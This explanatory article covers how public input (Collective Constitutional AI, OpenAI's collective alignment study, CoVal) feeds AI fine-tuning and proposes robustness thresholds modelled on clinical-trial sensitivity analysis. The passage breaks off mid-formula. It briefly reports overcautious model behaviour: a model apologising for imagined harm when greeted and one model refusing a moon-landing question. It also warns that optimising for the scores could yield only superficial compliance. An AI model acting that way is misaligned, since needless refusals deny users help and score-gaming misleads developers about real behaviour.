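# Robustness thresholds for public input before it informs AI training

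## How public input reaches an AI model

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This first stage of training teaches it language and many facts, but does not settle how it should behave, such as whether it should refuse a dangerous request, take a side in a political argument or admit that it is unsure. Developers settle these questions in a second stage, called fine-tuning, by adjusting the model with examples and judgements of good and bad responses. A public-input process collects many people's views on how an AI model should behave and turns them into guidance or training data.

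One common method of fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid workers compare responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, the preference model, to predict their picks, then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed a variant that uses a constitution, a written list of principles, in place of some of the human feedback. In this variant, outlined in Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a grader model compares two possible responses to each prompt in a database and selects the one that better fits a principle. The preference model learns from those selections. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) counts this as a gain in openness, since outsiders can read and dispute a list of principles more easily than the workers'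 choices.

A developer can train a model on rankings from a broad sample of people, let the public write the model's constitution, or use public views to revise a document that guides its own staff. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, is one such document. This last route is indirect. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target for training and evaluation, warns that training may lag behind the text, and says that staff from across the company give final approval to changes.

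### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, made the first documented attempt to train a model on a constitution from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account.

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, a sample meant to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. The organisers admitted only people who said they had recently read news about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had produced confused and off-topic submissions.

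Participants voted on Polis, an open-source platform that shows short statements one at a time and asks people to agree, disagree or pass. The organisers wrote 21 seed statements, seven of which drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. After casting 30 votes, participants could add their own statements for others to vote on. The statements, principles or model responses that participants judge are called the option set, or menu, and on Polis the menu grows while the process runs. A generator is the person or language model that writes the options or summarises the views collected. Here the organisers filled that role first, and then the participants. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, found a median of 23 seed statements across 119 Polis conversations, so 21 is typical.

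Huang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. The project's vote records fit that argument badly. Three seeds, on marginalised communities, historical injustice and the common good, each drew more than 920 votes from a pool of about 1,000 people, while many statements written by participants drew fewer than 200. Gelauff worked out from Polis's source code that it favours showing new statements and statements that separate the opinion groups. However, none of those three seeds reached the constitution, so wide exposure does not by itself show influence on the result. Nine of the 21 seeds did reach it, reworded or merged with others, but they include ideas, such as not endorsing torture, that participants might well have proposed anyway.

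Some of the published figures appear inconsistent. Participants cast 38,252 votes, and Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 per person, but dividing by the 1,002 participants gives 38. Anthropic took some of its figures from the raw data, before it removed invalid participants. A raw pool of roughly 1,100 voters would explain the average of 34, though neither account confirms this. The paper also gives both 1,127 and 275 as the number of statements participants submitted. The smaller figure is the number left after moderation. Statement identifiers in the vote records run past 900, which fits that reading.

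Curation means removing, merging, rewording and selecting participants' contributions after they make them, and moderation was its first step. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated alone, using criteria fixed in advance. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly phrased or technically infeasible, and reworded some others, changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users," for example. It removed about three quarters of the statements, a high share for the platform, where the conveners in Gelauff's collection rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted. Many of the removals must have been uncontroversial, but not all were routine. The moderators deleted a statement that the AI should report illegal activity because the model had no means of doing so, but a participant might have meant it as a view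 about what such a system owes to society.

### Selection by group-aware consensus

To choose among the 275 remaining statements, the organisers used group-aware consensus (GAC), a score from the Polis platform. Polis first places each participant on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, by a method called principal components analysis, and then gathers nearby participants into opinion groups with a clustering algorithm. In this case it found two groups. A statement's GAC is the product, over the groups, of the estimated probability that a member agrees with it:

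$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s),\qquad P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)=\frac{A_g+1}{N_g+2}$$

Here $A_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agreed with statement $s$, and $N_g$ is the number who voted on it, including those who passed. *Group Informed Consensus*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the makers of Polis, explains that the added 1 and 2 start the estimate at one half when nobody has voted and make it more stable when few people have.

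Suppose that 79 of 98 voters in group A agree with a statement, and 44 of 48 in group B. The estimates are 80/100 = 0.80 and 45/50 = 0.90, so the GAC is 0.72. If group A is instead almost unanimous, at 0.98, while group B is split, at 0.50, the GAC falls to 0.49, even if group A is so large that most participants agree. The score is designed so that a single opposed group can keep a statement from scoring well.

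A statement needed well over majority support to be included. The effective cut-off was a GAC of 0.723, which requires about 85% agreement in each group when there are two equally favourable groups. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the whole process as a kind of majority rule. That description fits the position of people who disliked an included principle, since it shaped the model despite their objection.

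Huang and colleagues chose the 0.723 cut-off to match the size of Anthropic's own constitution, without a theory of how much agreement is enough. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution, split the public statements into distinct ideas, and went down the GAC ranking until they had 95. Anthropic's training method had worked with a constitution of that size, and they did not want to risk a very different one. The cut-off was close to the median score of 0.70, so small differences in support decided some cases. In the project's vote records, "The AI should be kind" scored about 0.73 and was included, while "AI should be nice to the users" scored about 0.71 and was left out.

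The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. Each extra group multiplies the score by another number below 1, so three equally favourable groups would each need about 90% agreement to reach the same cut-off. The Computational Democracy Project warns that GAC can vary significantly with the grouping. When Gelauff recomputed the groups from the final votes, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations.

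### From statements to a trained model

Three people then independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by discussion. They wanted to avoid giving an idea extra weight because several participants had submitted it without seeing each other's versions. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better, and says it is not sure it made the right trade-off. Readers can check most of the merges in a table in the paper. However, for the principle on accepting all types of people, the table lists the source statements of a different principle, about asking users for clarification, so readers cannot trace that merge.

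In the last step, the team reworded the public statements as instructions that the grader model could use to choose between two responses. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The team considered inserting each statement unchanged into a fixed template, but preferred to stay close to the style that had worked before. The finished constitution has 75 principles and shares roughly half its concepts with Anthropic's own.

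Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and its answers to political survey questions were slightly less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues suspect that it more often declined to give opinions. They did not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

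Choices made after the votes also affected the models. The first versions of both models apologised for imagined harm when a user typed "hey", and the team fixed this by giving less weight to the training data on harmlessness. Anthropic also concluded that using one prompt database for both constitutions was probably a mistake, since some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any prompt in it. A principle can therefore pass through voting, moderation and merging and still have little effect on the model.

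### OpenAI's collective alignment study

Other developers also asked the public. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the views of 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States on how chatbots should interact with humans, before and after the participants deliberated. OpenAI funded ten teams to try out public-input processes, and many of the teams found that public views changed often. OpenAI then ran its own process.

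OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people who could read English and lived in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed between five and 20 artificial prompts rather than the Model Spec itself. OpenAI had selected prompts for which the ideal answer might be a matter of opinion. Participants ranked four possible responses to each prompt, explained their rankings, scored a set of ready-made criteria and could add their own.

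In this study, language models wrote the responses. According to OpenAI, three of the four responses were meant to cover different realistic opinions on how to answer, and GPT-4o, one of its chat models, wrote the fourth. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly different account, in which a model generated various points of view and then responses to match them, and the team drew four responses at random for each prompt. On either account, participants could criticise the four responses but could not add a fifth to the ranking, whereas participants on Polis could propose new statements.

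OpenAI compared the rankings with the Model Spec by building the Model Spec Ranker, a language model that ranks the same four responses according to the text of the Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. The figure depends on one model's reading of a document that leaves much to interpretation. OpenAI adds that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the ranker, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants' than the text alone would.

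OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec, and ran the ranker again to find which drafts raised agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher caught things the automated version missed, such as how much weight participants would give to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but could not work at the same scale. OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy, product plans and practical limits, and adopted some. OpenAI did not take the final wording back to the participants.

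### CoVal

Hitzig and colleagues, writing for OpenAI in January 2026, used the same study to produce CoVal, a public dataset on the reasons for people's preferences. After ranking the responses to a prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria. Other participants did not see these additions, so only the person who wrote a criterion rated it.

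In the first round of cleaning, language models removed criteria that were unclear, self-contradictory or irrelevant, which left 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. The team released two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, including ones that conflict. For CoVal-core, a language model helped rewrite and merge the criteria and select up to four highly rated, mutually compatible ones per prompt, with some human review.

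Condensing the criteria can drop a view that participants favoured. For a prompt about whether universal basic income would help the US economy, the full version included one criterion asking for a balanced account of both sides and another asking for a clear, one-sided stance. Participants rated both positively on average. The core version asks for thorough pros and cons and omits the request for a one-sided stance.

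The scoring rule for CoVal-full multiplies each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Only one person could rate each written-in criterion, so a ready-made criterion with 16 ratings counts for twice as much as a written-in one with the same average. This is a defensible precaution against odd individual views, but it also favors the criteria that were supplied at the start.

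Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new responses to 140 of the prompts, with 982 participants, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Participants preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers recommend CoVal mainly for research and for diagnosing how models behave, and warn that training a model to maximise the score could produce answers that meet the criteria only superficially.

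### Decision points and thresholds

The three projects had to make similar choices, and made them differently.

| Choice | Collective Constitutional AI | Collective alignment | CoVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 US adults familiar with generative AI | About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries | The same people |
| Option set | 21 seeds, then participants' statements | Four responses to each chosen prompt | Six ready-made criteria per prompt, then participants' own |
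| Generator | Organisers and participants | Language models | Ready-made list and participants |
| Curation | Moderation, merging and rewording by hand | Drafting by a language model or a researcher | Cleaning and merging by language models, with human review |
| Selection rule | Highest GAC, up to 95 ideas | Fit with participants' views, then internal review | Up to four compatible, highly rated criteria |
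| Destination | Constitution of one trained model | Model Spec | Public dataset |

A run is one complete execution of a public-input process, with one option set, one generator and one set of curation choices. If the first five choices in the table each had only two defensible settings, a project could carry out 32 different runs. Each of these projects reported one run, though OpenAI varied single steps. For example, it tried two ways of feeding disagreements to the automated drafter and got largely overlapping proposals.

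A robustness threshold is a stated level of stability that a result must reach before it may influence a model. The GAC cut-off of 0.723 is not such a threshold, because GAC measures how far participants agreed within one run. A statement with a score of 0.95 could still have been removed by a stricter moderator. CoVal's follow-up study comes closer, since it used new responses and some new people, but it kept the criteria fixed and had no pass mark. A robustness threshold would specify which choices to vary, how to measure the change and how much change is too much. For example, a developer might require that 90% of the principles in a constitution reappear when a second team moderates and merges the same 1,127 statements. The 90% is only an illustration, and any particular figure would be hard to justify.

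Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a numerical robustness threshold in its accounts of these projects. Huang and colleagues list sensitivity analyses, which repeat an analysis under changed assumptions, as future work. Hitzig and colleagues call them "an important next step" for the parts of CoVal that language models cleaned and condensed. In its March 2026 description of how it revises the Model Spec, OpenAI listed open comment within the company and approval by staff from many departments as safeguards, but no test of whether a public result would hold up in a second run. No regulator or standards body appears to have set a threshold either.

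## Stability: which changes a result should survive

A list of principles might stay the same when a second moderator merges the statements but change considerably when a second group of people votes. Stability therefore depends on the kind of change, so a robustness threshold has to specify which output should stay stable and under which kinds of change.

In symbols, let $F(p,g,m,c)$ be the output of a run with participants $p$, generator $g$, option set $m$ and curation $c$, and let $d$ measure how far apart two outputs are. The output is stable under a change of generator, for example, if

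$$d\big(F(p,g,m,c),\;F(p,g',m,c)\big)\le\delta$$

for every generator $g'$ that the organisers could reasonably have used. The choice of $\delta$, and the number of people and runs needed to estimate the difference, are separate problems.

### Four classes of change

A result only needs to survive changes that leave the question the same. The simplest is to ask different people from the same population. If another sample of US adults, recruited in the same way, produced a very different constitution, the original would mostly reflect who happened to answer. Sampling people from another country asks a new question, so the result may differ. Huang and colleagues note that international communities could arrive at different principles, and a method that gave every country the same constitution whatever its people thought would be useless.

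Changing the generator usually doesn't change the question being asked, so the result should stay largely the same. The public's view of chatbots, for example, should not depend on which company's model wrote the summary.

Changes to the option set are harder to judge, because new options can carry new information. If somebody adds a response that everyone prefers, it ought to win. But a new option can also reverse the order of two old ones. Suppose three people prefer response A to response B, and two prefer B to A. Averaging their positions gives A 1.4 and B 1.6, so A comes first. Now add response C. The three rank A, B, C, and the two rank B, C, A. The average for A is now 1.8 and for B still 1.6, so B comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The reversal can be defended, since ranking C above A may indicate a stronger dislike of A, but that evidence exists only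 because C was an option. Hitzig and colleagues explain that CoVal's follow-up study built its crowd ranking by averaging positions in this way.

Curation here includes the rule for scoring and selecting contributions. A result should survive when another team applies the same written criteria. If it does not, the criteria leave too much to the judgment of the people using them.

Organisers will find it hard to change only one of these things at a time. On Polis, participants write most of the statements, so a new sample brings a new option set with it. To isolate the effect of the people, Collective Constitutional AI would have had to show a new sample the same 275 statements and accept no others. A new generator also brings new options if it writes the responses that people rank. If it only summarises answers people have already given, organisers can replace it without changing anything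 else, so this is one of the easiest tests to run.

### Wording, ranking and behaviour

A public-input process can produce written principles, a ranking of options, and a trained model with particular behavior. Any one of these results can remain stable when another does not.

The wording of principles can change with little effect on how well they predict people's choices. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, studied a technique in which a language model looks at pairs of responses, proposes principles that would explain why people preferred one of each pair, and condenses them into a constitution. The constitution is then used to predict choices that were not used to produce it. The standard technique and a refined version produced noticeably different principles but predicted 64.5% and 65.5% of these choices, respectively.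 *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), which introduced the technique, had already warned that quite different constitutions can perform equally well on the same data.

Equal accuracy is weak evidence that two constitutions rank responses alike. Two constitutions that each predict 65% of choices could agree with each other on every pair, or on as few as 30% of them. Establishing whether they rank responses alike requires comparing their rankings directly.

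The ranking can also change when the wording stays the same. Clifford and colleagues gave the same principles to six language models. When two models both judged that a principle applied to a pair of responses, they chose the same response about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A single model repeating the task agreed with itself about 81% of the time. So some of the disagreement is noise between attempts, and the rest comes from differences in how the models interpret the text. The tests included several small models, and stronger ones might interpret the text more similarly.

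Part of the trouble is that a list of principles does not specify which one wins in a conflict. Clifford and colleagues compared two methods of choosing between responses. In one, a language model read the whole constitution and made the choice itself. In the other, a simple majority vote over the individual principles decided. The two methods chose the same response 73% of the time, and 78% with the refined principles. Anthropic's public constitution has the same gap, since Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left the trade-offs to the model.

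A model's behaviour depends on more than its constitution. Anthropic changed how its models answered "hey" by reweighting the training data, without changing the constitutions. Different constitutions can also produce similar behaviour. The public and standard constitutions shared only about half their concepts, yet people who chatted with both models hardly distinguished them on helpfulness. The models scored 6 and 8 on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, with margins of about 9 points. On harmlessness, the standard model led by 22 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just significant.

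The same two models still differed sharply when asked whether the moon landing was faked. The public model explained at length why scientists accept that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. A test can detect a change in behaviour only if it covers the subjects the principles address, so scores on a mathematics benchmark will be stable for almost any public input.

Huang and colleagues also used the same random seeds for both models. This helps to attribute the differences to the constitutions, but they describe only one training run for each. We don't know how much a model's behaviour would change if Anthropic trained it again on the same constitution with another seed. Clifford and colleagues had such a baseline in their 81%. Without one, it is hard to tell how large a difference in behaviour must be to be meaningful.

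Which output needs to be stable depends on how the result will be used. People read the Model Spec, so its wording matters in its own right. When a grader model uses a constitution in training, the grader's ranking matters more than the constitution's wording, and users see only the trained model's behaviour.

### New raters and new responses

In CoVal's follow-up study, Hitzig and colleagues asked a mix of original participants and new ones from 31 countries to rank three responses to each prompt. The first was the crowd's original favourite. The second was a version of it that a language model had rewritten to meet up to three more of the CoVal criteria. For the third, the model rewrote the favourite to be more helpful and clear, without seeing the criteria.

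Both returning and new participants individually preferred the higher-scoring response just over 60% of the time. Hitzig and colleagues also combined everyone's rankings into one crowd ranking for each prompt. CoVal-full scores ordered 75% of the pairs the same way as the crowd, and CoVal-core scores 76%, or roughly 2.3 of the three pairs per prompt in each case.

The crowd figure is higher because individuals disagree with one another. If 70% of people prefer response A, a score that favours A correctly predicts the crowd's preference but only 70% of individual preferences. Neither figure is more correct, but a developer who sets a threshold should say which one the threshold applies to, since the same data could pass on one and fail on the other.

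Old and new participants produced similar results, which is good evidence that the scores do not merely describe the people who wrote the criteria. But the new participants only ranked responses and did not write criteria, so the study does not show whether a new group would have asked for the same things. The prompts and the ready-made criteria also stayed the same.

CoVal also offers a rare measurement of how curation affects results. CoVal-full has about 15 criteria per prompt and CoVal-core usually has four, yet the two versions put pairs of responses in the same order about 90% of the time. Rankings are therefore stable under a large change of wording, but two facts make this less reassuring. One of the three responses had been written to satisfy criteria from CoVal-full, many of which survive in CoVal-core, so both versions were likely to rank it highly. The two versions also agree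 with each other more often than either agrees with the crowd, so they must share many of their mistakes.

When two responses had nearly the same score, the higher-scoring one won only slightly more often than chance. It won much more reliably when the gap was large, so a developer could treat wide gaps as settled and narrow ones as ties.

A result in the appendix shows how much these figures depend on the set of responses being compared. Against the rankings from the original study, CoVal-full agreed with the crowd on only 0.61 of pairs and CoVal-core on 0.58. Scores normally do better on the data they came from, but here they did worse. The original study had four responses per prompt, with a wider spread of scores, and Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of figures are hard to compare. That is a good reason to publish the set of responses with any agreement figure.

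Testing the effect of the menu alone requires a different design. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compares three ways of generating the menu of candidate responses, and uses a language model instructed to prefer traditional or survival-oriented answers to choose among them. Because the preference stays the same, if a model trained on one menu learns it better than a model trained on another, the menu is responsible. Organisers cannot hold real participants' preferences constant as precisely, but they could assign people at random to different menus.

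### Another model as writer

OpenAI acknowledges that the proposals from its automated process can change with the base model. The ranker's interpretation of the Spec determines where participants appear to disagree, and its new rankings then determine which drafts are kept. A different ranker could find different problems and approve different solutions. OpenAI varied whether the drafting model received conversations in large batches or one at a time, but left the comparison of base models to future research.

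*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), reports results from a related task. Several language models wrote consensus statements from the opinions that small groups of people in the UK had written on policy questions, such as whether to build new nuclear power stations. A classifier then judged whether each statement agreed with the proposal, disagreed or was ambiguous. The statement failed to match the group's majority position in 56% of cases for GPT-4.1 Nano, 60% for Apertus 8B and 63% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Habermas Machine, a larger system that the original experimenters had used for this purpose, also failed to do so in 56% of cases.

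These rates are high, but a consensus statement is supposed to find common ground, so it may reasonably sound ambiguous where three people out of five agree. The figures also measure each model's distance from the majority, not the distance between models. If the models answered the same questions, Llama and GPT-4.1 Nano must have taken different stances at least 7% of the time, because their error rates differ by that much. The true figure could be much higher.

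Gudiño-Rosero also retrained Llama to count the opinions on each side before writing, and gave it each opinion as a stance with a short list of reasons. For the same people, opinions and questions, the new statements took a different stance from the original model's in about 15% of cases. In a public-input process, roughly one conclusion in seven would then depend on how staff had set up the summariser. The result comes from a small model. The training and input format also changed together, so it is not clear which mattered more.

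Using several models does not necessarily make a result more stable. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had committees of language models deliberate on 12 policy scenarios. Tiny changes at the start could change the course of the discussion and the final decision. Removing the randomness from the software did not solve this, so a process that gives the same result each time it is rerun on the same input can still be unstable.

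*Beyond Preferences* (2026), which compares principles from two generation methods, provides more encouraging, or at least more ambiguous, evidence. Participants who rated 20 principles one at a time had no significant preference for either method's principles. But factuality, which was important when people chose between whole constitutions, ranked only tenth when they rated principles individually. A developer who tests principles one by one could conclude that the generation method makes no difference and miss its effect on the whole document.

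Results also vary with which people write the statements. Across the Polis conversations that Gelauff collected, a majority agreed with 70% of the statements that organisers wrote before voting began, compared with 84% of those that participants wrote. The two kinds of statement differ in content, so authorship may not be the cause. Still, a set with more organiser-written statements will tend to make the public look more divided.

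### Another way of scoring or sorting the answers

The clearest measurement of a scoring rule's effect comes from outside AI training. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, examined 100 groups of people who had discussed a four-card logic puzzle. A group reached full consensus if all its members ended with the same answer. The rate of consensus depended heavily on whose answers counted, even though the groups and their discussions were the same.

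| Whose answers count | Groups | Full consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Every member's last recorded answer, including silent members | 100 | 24.0% |
| Members who submitted an answer | 98 | 52.0% |
| Members who posted at least one message | 100 | 57.0% |

About a fifth of the participants never posted a message, and one silent person with an old answer could break a consensus. In the 45 groups where everybody spoke, the consensus rate was 51.1%. None of these rules is absurd, but agreement would look rare to a reader who saw only the top row and normal to one who saw only the bottom row.

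Unlike the puzzle, questions about how an AI should behave often have no correct answer, but public-input processes face the same choice about how to treat silence. GAC, for instance, counts people who pass in its denominator. If 80 people in each of two 100-voter groups agree with a statement, 10 disagree and 10 pass, its GAC is about 0.63, which is below Anthropic's cut-off of 0.723. If passes did not count, the score would be about 0.78, above the cut-off. In practice the cut-off would move too, because Anthropic took the top 95 ideas whatever their scores. Only statements that people passed on unusually often or unusually rarely would change places in the ranking.

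Gelauff provides some evidence on who would benefit from gentler moderation. Moderators rejected 1,212 statements that had already received at least ten votes from other people. Agreement with these statements was 9.3 percentage points lower than with comparable statements in the same conversation, mostly because more people passed, not because more objected. So on average, moderators removed statements that would have scored lower anyway. This average is weak evidence about any particular deletion, and it excludes statements that nobody else saw.

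When Gelauff restarted the grouping behind GAC from different random points, the opinion groups were identical in 97.8% of cases. But Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous grouping, so the outcome can depend on the order of the votes. A fresh calculation from the final votes gave a different number of groups in 42 conversations, and a higher number in 33 of those. Extra groups lower the scores, which would matter a great deal under a fixed cut-off but much less under a rule like Anthropic's, which depends on the ranking of the scores.

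### Repeating a whole process

Each of these studies changed one or two steps and kept the rest. None of the developers appears to have repeated a public-input process from the beginning through to a trained model, with new people and a new set of options.

*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that developers keep revising a model's constitution and record which provisions people still contest. It tests the proposal in a computer simulation, varying the share of bad actors in the population and the share of committee seats that well-meaning developers hold. Testing it in practice would take substantial effort because it requires repeated training runs, and the paper leaves that for later.

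Simulated participants could make it easier to repeat a process, but their results may not match those of real people. Shao replayed the human discussions with language models, giving each model one real participant's initial answer. In the 45 groups where everybody had spoken, the humans reached full consensus 51% of the time. The simulated groups did so 85% of the time with the model in its ordinary mode and 96% in its reasoning mode. On a subjective task, Shao reports that the simulated groups converged too little, so a developer could not apply the same correction to every task. Simulations may be useful for finding fragile steps before recruiting anyone, but a process that looks stable in simulation still has to be tested with real people.

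Organisers could repeat only the early stages, which would take fewer resources. They could divide their participants at random into two halves, start each half with different seed statements, have separate teams moderate and merge the results, and compare the two constitutions before training anything. This would test the option set and the curation together, but each statement would receive fewer votes. Researchers could also use existing Polis conversations to test how much the order of presentation matters. Gelauff found that a software fault made Polis show all statements with equal priority between March 2025 and July 2026, so they could compare conversations from before and during the fault, though the organisers and topics would differ as well.

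## Sensitivity analysis: what clinical trial rules require

The results of clinical trials also depend on decisions that could reasonably have gone another way. Some patients stop taking the drug, start a second one or never return for the final measurement, and statisticians must decide how to handle their data. Drug regulators have agreed on how a company should check whether its result depends on such decisions. Much of their method carries over to public-input processes, but it doesn't set a threshold for how robust a result must be.

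The rules come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common technical standards. ICH adopted them in November 2019 as the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, usually called E9(R1). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the same text as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). The US version is nonbinding guidance, and a company may take another approach if it satisfies the law. But Hendrix, Mallinckrodt and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease*, call the framework mandatory for trials that will support regulatory decisions.

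### From the question to the checks

Training slides from ICH (2021) use a diabetes drug to show why a trial needs a precise question. Suppose a company wants to know how much the drug lowers blood sugar after 24 weeks. Some patients will need extra "rescue" medication during that time. The company could measure the drug's effect whether or not patients took the extra medication, the effect if none had been available, or the effect only among patients who would not need it. A drug could do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

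An estimand is a precise statement of the quantity a study should estimate. In a trial it specifies the treatments, the population, the outcome for each patient and the summary that compares the groups, such as a difference in averages. It also specifies how to handle intercurrent events, such as switching drugs or death, which happen after treatment starts and either change what a measurement means or make it impossible to take.

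The company then works through the remaining steps in order:

1. Choose a main method of estimation that fits the estimand.
2. State the assumptions behind the method.
3. Plan, in advance, further analyses that relax those assumptions for the same estimand.
4. Report the results of all of them.

The order matters because a company could otherwise pick whichever quantity its data happened to estimate well.

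A sensitivity analysis has to keep the estimand fixed. The FDA classes other analyses that help explain the data as supplementary and gives them less weight. It also recommends changing assumptions in a structured way, because changing several at once makes it hard to tell which one caused a difference, as with Gudiño-Rosero's retrained summariser. In the final report, the company should say whether it planned each analysis in advance or added it before or after the trial was unblinded.

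A method that makes many or strong assumptions calls for more extensive sensitivity analysis. The FDA warns that if nobody can thoroughly investigate the effect of departures from those assumptions, the combination of estimand and method "might not be acceptable for decision-making." This is the closest the guideline comes to a robustness threshold, and it could keep a result from being used even if no sensitivity analysis has contradicted it.

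### Two estimands in one pair of trials

Hendrix and colleagues, some of whom work for Novo Nordisk, describe how this worked in evoke and evoke+, two trials of the company's drug semaglutide in 1,855 and 1,953 people with early Alzheimer's disease. The main outcome was the change in a dementia score over 104 weeks.

The company defined two primary estimands. The one for regulators was the drug's effect regardless of whether people stopped taking it, because regulators decide for large groups of patients, many of whom will stop. The other was the effect if everyone had stayed on the drug, which may matter more to doctors and patients. For both, the company gave participants who died a score that reflected severe decline. The analysis for regulators included scores recorded after people stopped the drug, and the other analysis left them out.

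For both estimands, the statisticians planned a tipping-point analysis, which finds how far an assumption must fail before the conclusion changes. In the analysis for regulators, they filled in missing final scores using scores from similar participants. To check the result, they would add penalties to the filled-in scores and look for the combinations that would overturn it. As *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* explains, this shows how wrong the assumption would have to be, even though researchers cannot tell from the data why the values are missing.

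The trials found that semaglutide did not slow the disease. They also show that practice is less orderly than the guideline. The company updated its estimands during the trials after feedback from health authorities, although the FDA warns that such changes can reduce a trial's credibility. Hendrix and colleagues list five other late-stage Alzheimer's trials published since 2020 that did not mention estimands, though some were probably designed before the guideline existed. In *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (December 2025) still listed topics in the guideline that needed clarification.

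A tipping point shows that a result is robust if the conclusion changes only when the missing patients are assumed to have done implausibly badly. The guideline gives no figure for what counts as implausible and leaves that to discussion between the company and the regulator. There is a reasonable case against a universal figure. *Ten tips for successful assessment of risk of bias in randomized trials*, which gives advice on judging trials for medical reviews, warns that cut-offs for the amount of missing data are often meaningless, because their importance depends on why the data are missing. A developer that wants a numerical robustness threshold will have to get it elsewhere, for example from the equivalence margins that trials use to decide whether two treatments work equally well.

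### An estimand for a public constitution

Huang and colleagues did not write an estimand for Collective Constitutional AI, but their account contains enough detail to reconstruct one.

| Part of the estimand | In a drug trial | In Collective Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients with the disease | US adults familiar with generative AI |
| What people receive | Drug or placebo | The 275 moderated statements |
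| Question for each person | How did the disease change? | Do you agree that an AI should behave this way? |
| Intercurrent events | Stopping the drug, death | Passing on a statement |
| Summary measure | Difference in average change | GAC across two opinion groups |

The estimand here would be the GAC that each of the 275 statements would have if every person in the population had voted on all of them, with a pass counted as not agreeing. The analogy with a trial is imperfect, because a trial estimates the effect of one treatment compared with another, whereas this estimand describes a level of support without comparing it to anything.

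Writing down the question helps distinguish passes from missing votes, which can both look like gaps in the data. A pass is an answer, so the definition of the estimand must include how to count it. A vote is missing if the participant never saw the statement, because the question covers everybody's view of every statement.

Most of the votes are missing in this sense. With 1,002 participants and 275 statements, participants cast 38,252 of 275,550 possible votes, or about 14%. The main method therefore assumes that people who did not see a statement would have agreed with it as often as those who did. The Polis software makes a similar assumption when it forms opinion groups. It fills each unseen vote with the statement's average before it maps the participants (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*).

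Having 86% of the votes missing sounds disastrous, but the percentage alone says little. A poll of 139 people chosen at random from 1,002 would give a reasonable estimate of what all 1,002 think. The trouble is that Polis does not choose at random. The priority of a statement $c$ is

$$\Big[P_a(c)\,\big(1-P_p(c)\big)\,\big(1+E(c)\big)\,\big(1+2^{\,3-N(c)/5}\big)\Big]^2$$

where $P_a$ and $P_p$ are the estimated shares of people who agree and pass, $N$ is the number of votes so far, and $E$ measures how strongly a vote on the statement separates people on the map. The last factor is 9 for a statement with no votes and falls to 2 after 15 votes.

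The formula uses no information about the participant, so the software does not pick sympathetic people for each statement, but bias can still enter in other ways. People who took part early could not vote on statements submitted later, and people who stopped after 30 votes saw fewer statements than those who continued. The formula also gives priority to statements that have already won agreement. If the first few voters happen to reject a statement, it gets fewer chances to recover, while a statement they happen to support gets more votes, which tend to correct its score. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* mentions another concern, that people may vote "pass" on expert opinions because of their technical language. Frequent passes also lower a statement's priority.

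### A tipping point for unseen votes

How different would the unseen votes have to be to change the result? Let $T$ be the 85% agreement that each of two equally favourable groups needs to reach the GAC cut-off of 0.723. If a share $f$ of the participants voted on a statement and a share $p$ of those voters agreed, the statement falls below the cut-off once the remaining participants would agree at a rate lower than

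$$u^*=\frac{T-fp}{1-f}$$

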